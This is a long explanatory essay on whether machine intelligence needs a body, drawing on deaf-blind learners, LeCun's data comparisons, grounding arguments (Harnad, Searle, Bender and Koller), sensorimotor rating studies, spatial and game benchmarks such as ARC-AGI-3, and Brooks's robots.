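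Keller's breakthrough came when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* that Keller was connecting a word to a feeling, not to other words. She could also smell, taste, walk and climb, and she could see and hear until she was nineteen months old, by which age most children have begun to understand speech. Her life therefore can't show that language is enough without sensation, but it does show that a person can become highly educated without sight or hearing after infancy. It also shows that touch can convey a whole language, even at a small fraction of the rate at which eyes take in a scene.

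Four students from a school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, graduated in psychology from Moscow State University in the 1970s. According to Efimov and his co-authors, supporters of this Soviet teaching experiment said that the four had been deaf and blind from birth and had started with no mental life, which would prove that teaching can create a mind from nothing. It later emerged that they had lost their sight and hearing after learning to speak. Two still had some hearing, and the other two could see well enough to travel across the city alone.

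Dubrovsky was himself a leading critic of the experiment, so this is one side's account of a bitter argument. But any one of those facts, if true, would make the case useless as a test of a mind without sensory input. Efimov and colleagues also observe that deaf-blind children learn language through gestures and touch, and still rely on both after learning to read and write.

All of these people had bodies that ate, felt pain and moved, and each was missing only one or two channels and could rely on others. Their cases show that no single channel they lacked is essential to human thought, but not that a person could think without any of these channels.

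### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs the company AMI, thinks that text alone will never lead to human-level AI. His best-known argument is about quantity. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, that makes

$$16{,}000 \text{ h} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s/h} \times 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

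A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10^14 bytes, according to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*. A child takes in about as much data in its first four years.

LeCun used to claim much more. The table compares his 2024 claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) with his more recent one.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
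| Data rate from the eyes | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Child's visual input by age four | 10^15 bytes | 10^14 bytes |
| Text used to train a model | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 10^14 bytes |
| Child's input divided by the model's | 50 | 1 |

French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that LeCun gave the newer totals at the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026, where he said that "a four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs". The Next Web's headline, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, still puts the child ahead, which his current figures don't support. The comparison is also weak evidence, because the child's advantage shrank from fifty times to none in two years and the next generation of models may train on more text.

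The lower data rate is better supported. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea pig retinas while showing them natural kinds of motion. They calculated that a whole guinea pig retina sends about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many output cells, so it would send around 10 million bits a second, according to Live Science. That is 1.25 megabytes a second per eye, or 2.5 for both, though adding the eyes together counts much of the scene twice. The older figure is closer to the most the optic nerves could carry, which *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts at about 100 million bits a second per eye, or 25 megabytes a second for both.

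The comparison also applies only to models trained on text alone. GR00T 2 was trained on first-person video that runs more than six times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and it still can't do what a four-year-old can. The number of hours evidently doesn't explain the whole difference, although, as Brooks objected, video leaves out touch.

### What should one count?

A byte from the eye and a byte of text may not contain the same amount of useful information. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes of data but probably learns little from it. LeCun concedes that video is redundant, but argues that it is also full of information about how the world works, and that this is how children learn about gravity without labels. Learners do need regularities, because nobody could learn to predict pure noise, however much of it they received.

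Text is redundant too, though probably less so. In the 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each character of English carries about one bit of new information, because readers can guess most letters from those before them. Computers usually store a character as eight bits, so an ideal compression program could shrink English text to about an eighth of its size.

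Zheng and Meister count far more strictly, estimating the rate of human behaviour from how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is 10 bits a second at one bit per character. A champion Rubik's Cube solver inspects a scrambled cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on a blindfold. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the solver takes in about 65 bits, or nearly 12 a second. Other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30 or more for reading.

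At 10 bits a second, a child would take in 576 million bits, or 72 megabytes, over 16,000 waking hours. By Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, a model's 10^14 bytes of text would contain about 10^14 bits, roughly 170,000 times as much. The child's input is therefore either equal to the model's or a tiny fraction of it, depending on what one counts.

The stricter count probably leaves out too much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it includes only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a person hits but not how hard. The New York Times (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who objects that the count omits the unconscious control of standing and walking. It also leaves out sights that never affect a decision, though a child could learn from them.

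Zheng and Meister reply that such unconscious learning may amount to very little. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adjusted to a world where lines lay within a 40-degree range instead of the usual 180. That adjustment requires learning only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But this example is narrow, because two bits may be enough to describe how the edges in a scene lean, but certainly not what dogs look like or how milk spills.

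A simpler objection to LeCun is that blind children get none of the 10^14 bytes, yet they learn to speak and reason. He could answer that touch and hearing also provide a rich stream of data, and that it doesn't matter which sense the stream comes through. That would be reasonable, but he would have to give up the claim that the quantity of visual data explains why children understand so much.

### Learning words from one child's camera

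Researchers have also tested what vision contributes by giving a machine what one child saw and heard. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues at New York University used recordings from a head camera that an Australian boy called Sam wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period and came with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

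Their model had one network for images and another for words, and its training data had no labels showing which object a word referred to. Training made the representations of a frame and an utterance more similar if the two occurred at the same moment, and less similar if they were mismatched. If people often said "ball" while a ball was in view, the representations of the word and of the ball's appearance would gradually become similar.

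The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures from Sam's recordings. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances so the words no longer matched the video, it did no better than chance. A much larger model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored only about five points higher on this test. On clean photographs of unfamiliar examples of 64 kinds of object, Sam's model scored 34.7%.

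The experiment shows that a learner can link some words to things without a body of its own or built-in knowledge of objects, and with very little data. But Sam had a body, and he used it to turn his head towards what interested him and to pick things up and hold them in front of the camera. The adults around him talked about what he was doing. Like the kittens carried in Held and Hein's gondola, the model had no control over what it saw, but it benefited from somebody else's choices. It also received the speech as written words, while Sam had to find the words in a stream of sound. Matching "ball" to pictures of balls is also only a small part of knowing what a ball is.

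Later work has strengthened the result but not extended it very far. Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with over 500 hours of automatically transcribed recordings from all three children in the original collection, and models trained on each child's data learned to match words to objects. The BabyView project has since recorded many more children with better cameras. Models trained on its videos improved with more data but still performed worse than those trained on curated collections of images. Video from a child's viewpoint is therefore not especially good training data for current learning methods, however useful the same experience may be to children.

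### Twenty million words against twenty-two trillion

Models receive far more language than children do, however. Children hear about two to seven million words a year. At five million a year, a four-year-old has heard 20 million. A model's 30 trillion tokens are about 22.5 trillion words, over a million times as many. Even a thirteen-year-old has probably heard fewer than 100 million.

Part of this gap arises because the model learns more than the child does. It can answer questions about tax law in dozens of languages, which no four-year-old can do. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, allows a fairer comparison by limiting developers to 100 million words. The best entry in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words on some tests of grammar and comprehension. Grammar, at least, seems to need far less text than the largest models are trained on. The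 competition's models still fell short of people on many tests, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

If the body explained the gap, a model given pictures along with words should need far fewer words. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas found that pictures helped models learn word meanings, but almost only when the models had very little text. The benefit sometimes disappeared when the models could also learn from the way words occur together. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, no entry that combined text with images beat the organisers' own baseline. Pictures are a poor substitute for handling things, so the evidence from blind children and those with weak muscles is more important here. It too suggests that no particular bodily channel is responsible for the gap.

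LeCun has also proposed an explanation other than quantity. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that children choose what to learn from, whereas engineers make that choice for a model. Newborns already turn towards faces and speech, and infants look longest at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complicated. Babies also begin with blurred vision and muscles that move together in groups, which makes their first learning tasks easier. The body therefore helps set the order in which babies learn, though a programmer could presumably imitate this in software.

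Much of this selection must be inborn, since it starts at birth. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow found that deaf children whose parents don't sign invent gestures and combine them in a consistent order, which their parents' gestures lack. This is further evidence that children bring something of their own to language. The inborn contribution can't be a large store of facts, because Zheng and Meister calculate that the human genome could hold at most 0.8 gigabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. But a good way of learning can be compact, just as the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the text the model learns from.

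Learning can also depend on having another person in the room. Between 6 and 12 months, babies become worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers play with and read to American nine-month-olds over twelve sessions, and afterwards these babies could still hear a Mandarin contrast that others their age no longer could. Babies who got the same material from a video or sound recording learned nothing.

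Children can learn to talk without lessons. Marisa Casillas and colleagues studied a Mayan village in southern Mexico where adults talk directly to young children for less than four minutes an hour, and found that the children reached the early milestones of speech at about the usual age. The children were surrounded by people talking to one another and could follow what those people were doing.

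Inborn preferences and the company of other people currently explain the word gap better than sight or walking do, although nobody has measured how much each contributes. But those preferences evolved in animals that had to move, eat and avoid danger. If they are why 20 million words are enough for a child, then the child benefits from its ancestors' bodies as well as its own, and an AI developer has to design in the same head start or make up for it with more data.

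## Can a model trained on text and images understand the physical world?

Developers can make up for a missing body with data only if the data contain what a body would have taught. Some philosophers and linguists think no amount of text can contain it. Models have nevertheless learned a good deal from text about colours, places and games, and several research groups have measured the extent of that knowledge.

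### A Chinese dictionary for someone who knows no Chinese

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad illustrates the problem by asking the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Looking up a character leads only to more characters, so the learner could memorise the whole book and still not know which character stands for a horse.

An adult might eventually manage it, as scholars have deciphered dead languages. Harnad argues that those scholars already spoke a language and knew what the world was like, so they could make sensible guesses. In the harder version of his story, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought a computer that only manipulates symbols was in this position.

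In Harnad's solution, only some words need their own link to the world. A child who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise the first zebra they see. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Harnad and several colleagues treated dictionaries as networks of words that define other words, and estimated the smallest set from which a reader could learn all the rest through definitions. It came to about 1% of the dictionary, or about 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000.

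Definitions leave out a lot, such as what cinnamon smells like. But if the estimate is roughly right, a model might need direct contact with the world for only a small part of its vocabulary, and captioned photographs could provide some of that contact.

### A body for the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle had raised a related problem ten years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and copies out an answer. Chinese speakers outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same kind of thing, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

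One objection, which Searle called the robot reply, was to put the computer inside a robot, where a camera and arms would connect its symbols to what it saw and did. Searle first pointed out that this concedes manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms. He doesn't know this and follows the rulebook as before, so he still understands no Chinese.

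Searle argues that a program doesn't understand Chinese just because it converses perfectly, and that attaching it to a robot doesn't help. If he is right, both sides of the debate about bodies have a problem. Ma and Narayanan suggest that a system escapes Searle's argument if it can act on the world and perceive the results. But Searle's robot can do both, so they need a further reason to think such a system escapes the argument.

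In *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), Harnad objected to Searle's claim that his Chinese room argument rules out understanding in robots. A camera turns light into electrical signals, which is a physical process and not a step in a program. Searle, as the man in the room, can do all the work with symbols without understanding them, but he can't do the camera's work without seeing something. A robot therefore includes parts that he doesn't replace. The objection is fair, though it doesn't show that any robot understands.

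Searle's argument is also not evidence about what machines can do, because he assumes that the room gives perfect answers. It therefore doesn't help settle whether a model can plan a kitchen or steer a robot.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument that predicts failures. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it gradually learns to predict how one of the islanders will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place in the conversation.

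The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can reply with praise that would suit almost any invention. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks apart from the words.

Bender and Koller separate form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation:

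$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something other than language. A system trained only on form is given the expressions but not the intentions, so the paper concludes that it can't learn the relation.

When Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears. That doesn't refute the argument by itself, since the octopus had overheard only two people, while the internet is full of advice about bears. But Bender and Koller held that the amount of text makes no difference in principle to whether a model understands. If they are right, a model can give practical advice about things it doesn't understand, and the octopus's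 failure to give such advice is a less reliable sign that it lacks understanding than the story suggests.

Bender and Koller's argument concerns models trained only on linguistic form, and they accept that other data can supply what form lacks. A captioned photograph pairs words with something outside language, so their argument doesn't rule out that a model trained on text and images learns some meaning.

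### What text gives away about the world

One reply to the octopus story is that text contains information about the world because people write about the world. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from how often newspapers mentioned them together. Cities that are close together tend to appear in the same articles, so the text contains rough information about their locations, even though nobody put it there on purpose.

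Text also contains traces of bodily experience. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, had 291 Mandarin speakers rate words on eleven scales. Six scales covered the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five covered actions with body parts such as the hands or mouth. A simple statistical model then predicted the ratings from representations learned from text alone. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with the real ratings, where 1 would be perfect, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. The statistical model had human ratings to learn from, so the experiment shows that text contains this information, but not that a language model would use it unprompted.

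In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a network to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a simple grid world. The network learned by imitating a program that could already carry them out, and its representations of words initially contained no information about their meaning. After training, its representations of 108 instructions were arranged much like those of large language models. The alignment score was 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1, nearly as high as the score between two language models.

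The 108 instructions combined a few verbs with three kinds of object and six colours, so any system that sorted them by verb, object and colour would produce a similar arrangement. The similarity would be striking if the vocabulary were rich. Still, the result shows that learning by acting and learning from text can lead to the same simple categories.

Another reply is that a word's use can fix much of its meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. This is plausible for a word like "mortgage", but much less so for "sour". Someone who knows how mortgages relate to loans, houses, interest and missed payments knows most of what there is to know about them, and text describes all these relations.

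The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein is usually cited for linking the meaning of words to their use, which for him included actions as well as language. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a builder calls out "slab" and his assistant brings him one. Fetching the slab is part of how the two men use the word, but a transcript of their speech would leave it out.

For words like "left" and "right", text supplies nearly all the relations between the words and lacks only a link to actual directions in the world. In *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964), the writer Martin Gardner asked how people could explain "left" to distant aliens by radio, without pointing to anything both sides could see. They could say that left is the opposite of right, and that someone who faces north has west on the left, but an alien who had the two words the wrong way round would find all of this consistent. Physicists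 found an experiment in 1957 whose outcome would show which is which, but the aliens would have to carry it out. One photograph with the caption "the cup is to the left of the plate" would also be enough.

### Comparing a model's concepts with people's

To find out where models' knowledge of words departs from people's, researchers can ask both to rate the same words. For example, they might ask how strongly people experience a rose, a soup, a drum and an idea through smell. They then compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

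$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. If people rank the rose first and the soup second, and a model swaps them but ranks the rest the same way, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

A single scale can't show how concepts relate to each other, so researchers also use representational similarity analysis. They treat each word's ratings as coordinates and measure the distance between every pair of words. If pasta scores 4 for taste and 3 for smell, noodles 4 and 2, and roses 0 and 4, then pasta is 1 unit from noodles and about 4.1 from roses. Researchers calculate these distances separately for people's ratings and the model's, then correlate the two sets. A model whose ratings are all a little too high can still do well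 if it puts pasta near noodles and far from roses.

Xu, Peng and colleagues used both methods in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They had four models rate about 4,442 words and compared the results with ratings from surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is, had no direct connection with a particular sense or movement. The other eleven covered the same senses and body parts as the Chinese study. The models' initial responses were that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how humans experience each word.

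People don't agree perfectly with each other, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The table shows how often they found no shortfall.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro together |
|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

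Overall, the models' ratings matched people's least closely on movement, but the pattern varied by model. When Xu and colleagues compared distances between words, the two OpenAI models did nearly as well on the senses as on the general scales, but much worse on movement. Google's two models were about equally poor on the senses and movement. GPT-4 did well on some bodily scales. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions, compared with 0.93 for pleasantness.

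GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were mostly on scales that people's ratings link to sight, such as how easy something is to picture. The strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in how much each scale improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26% from PaLM 2 to Gemini. Scales linked to touch also improved, perhaps because people can usually see the things they can touch.

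Images may not fully explain GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 was also better in other ways. Xu and colleagues report in a supplementary check that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4, which they take as support for their finding that the senses and movement remain difficult. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained without images, so its result also suggests that better training on text can produce much of the improvement.

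They offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. Text may contain little about movement because people seldom describe how they move, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. A later experiment favours the first explanation, at least for ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. On the similarity comparison, its agreement with people rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement about movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

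A model therefore doesn't need a body to produce ratings much like people's, but it is less clear what the extra training taught it. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead of on ratings, its ratings hardly improved. Training on ratings may have taught it more about how people use a rating scale than about what the experiences are like.

Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in May and June 2023, and the models they tested are now several generations old. The closest follow-up on 2026 models, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), concerns abstract words. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first experiment, each model was asked to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 nouns, as people had done in an earlier study. Another model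 sorted the answers into four groups: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and word associations.

The best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did not match people's answers any better. A second experiment with different words gave similar results.

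When the researchers instead asked for ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales, the best model reached 0.76 out of a possible 0.89, and larger models did better. The models could evidently report that a word is connected with emotion, even though they seldom mentioned emotion when listing things freely. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that more training on text probably won't close the gap in free answers. That may be right, but free answers also depend on style. Developers train chatbots to give informative answers, and a person taught to write like an encyclopedia might also answer "justice" with "law" and "courts" and leave out the anger of being cheated. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what a model knows than the lists, which are better evidence of what it mentions without being asked.

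### Tests of space, and of a body within it

Ratings of words don't show whether a model can use what it knows about the physical world. Tests with pictures and videos are more direct, and people still did better than models on those published between May and August 2026.

The gap between people and models depends heavily on the task. On *VGenST-Bench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions about space and time in videos, people scored 99.0% and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 85.9%. *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can reconstruct a spatial arrangement, was much harder, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.3%, 33.3% and 28.3% on its three tasks. The scores of thirty people also fell on the later tasks, but much less.

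*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) separates several skills and compares models that answer in words with models that answer by producing an image. The table gives the scores for people and for the best model of each kind.

| Skill | People | GPT-5.4, in words | GPT Image 2, in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 97.4% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| Understanding | 85.7% | 44.3% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning | 77.9% | 56.6% | 41.8% |
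| Interaction | 87.6% | 69.7% | 56.8% |
| Overall | 87.8% | 61.0% | 54.5% |

GPT-5.4 is furthest behind people on understanding, by 41 points, and only 21 behind on reasoning, which suggests that long chains of reasoning aren't these models' main problem. *Show, Don't Tell* attributes much of the difficulty to keeping track of spatial relations when the viewpoint changes. People do this whenever they walk round a table, so they may learn it through having a body. But a model could also practise it on images of one scene from many angles, so the weakness doesn't show that models need a body to overcome it.

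Knowing where things are is also different from knowing what they are for. On a test described in *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 73.8%. The leading commercial models were good at mapping a space but weaker on questions about function. Their weaker results on function are a little surprising if their knowledge comes from text, since people write a great deal about what kettles and light switches do. One possible reason is that the model has to apply this knowledge to particular objects in a video.

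A test with a simulated body comes closer to the question of embodiment. When a model fails to steer a body through a room, the model may have made a bad decision, or the body may have lost its balance. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) excludes problems with balance and motor control, and tests only how the model chooses what the body should do next. Models still failed to track where the body was, whether it had reached its goal and whether it had hit an obstacle.

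This supports critics who think that training on other people's text and pictures leaves out something basic, because a photograph seldom shows where the photographer's body is. But people also sense the position of their limbs through nerves in their muscles and joints, so the fairest human baseline would be a person who steers the same simulated body with only the information that the model gets.

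All these tests appeared before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the scores may already be too low for the best models.

### Surface rules or a model of the world?

Failures like these fit the AI researcher Benjamin Spiegel's argument, in *AGI is Not Multimodal* (June 2025), that models look as if they understand the world because they have learned surface rules about symbols. A person rejects the sentence "The piano is inside the teacup" by thinking of the sizes of pianos and teacups, but a model could reject it because words for large furniture hardly ever appear in that pattern in text. With enough rules of this kind, the model would nearly always give the same answers as someone who knew what pianos were.

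Spiegel thought that adding images and sound wouldn't solve the problem. He expected that combining separate kinds of data would not, in the near term, produce human-level AGI, which would have to plan movements, reason about sensing and acting, and coordinate with people. He wanted researchers to start with a system that interacts with its environment and let its ways of processing images and language develop from that interaction.

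The best-known evidence that models learn more than surface rules comes from the board game Othello. For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "C5, D6". The training data didn't include the rules or any picture of the board. The network still chose legal moves more than 99.9% of the time, even when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so memorising games can't explain its accuracy.

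Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the activity inside the network. The probe was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on an untrained network. Finally, they altered the activity so that it represented a slightly different board, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This result is the most important because it shows that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves.

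A network can also give good answers with a bad model of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. It found valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas someone with a correct map would have found a way round the closures.

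These experiments used small networks, each trained on one thing, so neither settles what a large model has learned. The Othello result refutes the general claim that predicting symbols can produce only surface rules. It doesn't refute Spiegel's view of the physical world, because Othello is itself made of symbols. A list of moves determines the position of every disc, but no description of a kitchen determines exactly how a wet plate will slide. The taxi experiment suggests that a good way to test larger models is to change the world slightly and see whether they cope.

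### Learning the rules by playing

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark takes this idea further by giving a model a world it has never encountered. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026. It consists of simple, abstract games on a grid of coloured cells, which a player explores one move at a time with no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal.

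A player might press a button and find that a coloured bar gets longer, then discover that the bar blocks a path and that reaching a certain cell ends the level. To do well, the player has to experiment, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all the games. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed a level. The test measures how efficiently a player learns as well as whether the player finishes, so trying every possible move isn't enough.

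Astra's score depended greatly on how it kept track of earlier moves:

- In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Its best score was 62.7%.
- With OpenAI's own context management, software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it grew too long. The best score was 99.9%.

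OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure and mentions the different settings in a footnote. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare companies. The gap was even larger at low reasoning effort, where Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the other. The games and possible moves were the same in both, so much of what held Astra back in the standard set-up was memory.

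With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

Astra's notes also suggest that it learned more than surface rules. It invented a compact shorthand for each game's objects, positions and controls. In one note, it planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to get through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. People in the baseline test had no such tools, so comparing their results with Astra's in that set-up isn't fair. But a system that writes down how a new world works, predicts what will happen and corrects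 its mistakes is using a model of that world in any ordinary sense.

ARC-AGI-3 also separates acting on the world from having a physical body, which usually go together in animals. Astra's own moves caused what it saw next, as the walking kitten's did in Held and Hein's carousel. Astra's success shows that a system can discover unfamiliar rules by acting, without physical sensors or limbs.

OpenAI trained Astra by trial and error as well as on text and images, so its performance in the games doesn't show that reading and looking at pictures are enough to understand the physical world. Someone who thinks that intelligence needs interaction can count the result as support. The game might even count as a simple form of embodiment under Fellous and colleagues' broad definition, which includes simulated systems.

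The physical world is also much less orderly than these games. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that Astra's result doesn't make it AGI. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, and nothing changes while the model is choosing a move. A cup on a wet tray may slide differently each time, and it can keep sliding while the model decides how to respond. Astra's provisional reliability with the real robot arm in the PhAIL test was 64.1%, even though the goal was known in advance. A harder test could combine the games' unfamiliar rules with a physics simulation that keeps running while the model decides what to do.

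## Is a body necessary, useful or a handicap for machine intelligence?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them, without limbs or physical senses. Some researchers still expect a machine to need a body to be generally intelligent. Others think a body would help but isn't necessary. Some differences between brains and computers suggest that a body could even hold a machine back.

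### Brooks and the robot that collected drink cans

Rodney Brooks of MIT made the best-known case for bodies in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Most AI programs of the time used symbols to reason about a simplified description of the world. Brooks pointed out that an elephant can't play chess, but that it would be unfair to say it has no intelligence worth studying. He proposed that an intelligent system needs representations physically linked to the world, and therefore needs sensors and motors. He was no longer interested in typed input and output, which Turing had chosen for his test.

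Brooks also argued from evolution, as Moravec had when he used how long ago animals' abilities evolved to explain why movement is hard for machines. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to things, and he concluded that engineers should start by building something like an insect.

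His robots had no central model of their surroundings. He built each controller in layers that connected sensors directly to actions, a design he called the subsumption architecture. In a robot named Allen, the layers worked like this:

1. The lowest layer moved the robot away from anything that came too close.
2. The next layer made it wander about.
3. The top layer picked out a distant place and steered towards it.

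A higher layer could override a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles.

Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. One part of its controller drove it towards tables and another looked for can-like shapes, but no part sent the arm a message that the robot had arrived. Instead, the arm's program monitored the wheels and made the arm reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Brooks summed up the approach by saying that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date.

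This approach worked very well for simple robots. Brooks's six-legged Genghis walked over rough ground, and iRobot, a company he co-founded, has sold tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners since 2002. It was much less successful at producing human abilities. In 1993 Brooks and his students began building Cog, a humanoid torso that was supposed to develop such abilities by interacting with people and objects. Cog learned to saw wood and turn a crank but never came close to a toddler's abilities.

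Reasoning and language have since advanced furthest in systems that never had the abilities Brooks wanted to build first. Defenders of Brooks can point out that language models rely on those abilities indirectly, because people with bodies wrote their training text. But this means a machine can get at least some of the benefits of a body without having one.

### Can I eat this banana?

More recently, Tan and Jaiswal argued in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (2023) that language is not enough. Their best example is the question "Can I eat this banana, and why?" The answer depends on who owns the banana, whether the person asking is allergic, whether the meal has begun, and whether it is made of wax. Even if the question is only about ripeness, any explanation eventually relies on somebody having eaten a banana of that colour without getting ill.

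The example shows that some knowledge began with bodily experience. But most people who avoid death cap mushrooms have never been poisoned by one and learned from what happened to others.

Tan and Jaiswal also object to definitions of AGI that treat movement as mere robotics. They say the same reasoning could be used to remove vision and then language, until only abstract planning was left. Planning itself depends on physical facts. A robot can't plan a route through a building without knowing whether it fits under the doorways and whether the floor can bear its weight. This is a good reason to give a planner information about its body, though it is possible to plan for a body one doesn't have, as architects do when they design for lorries and wheelchairs.

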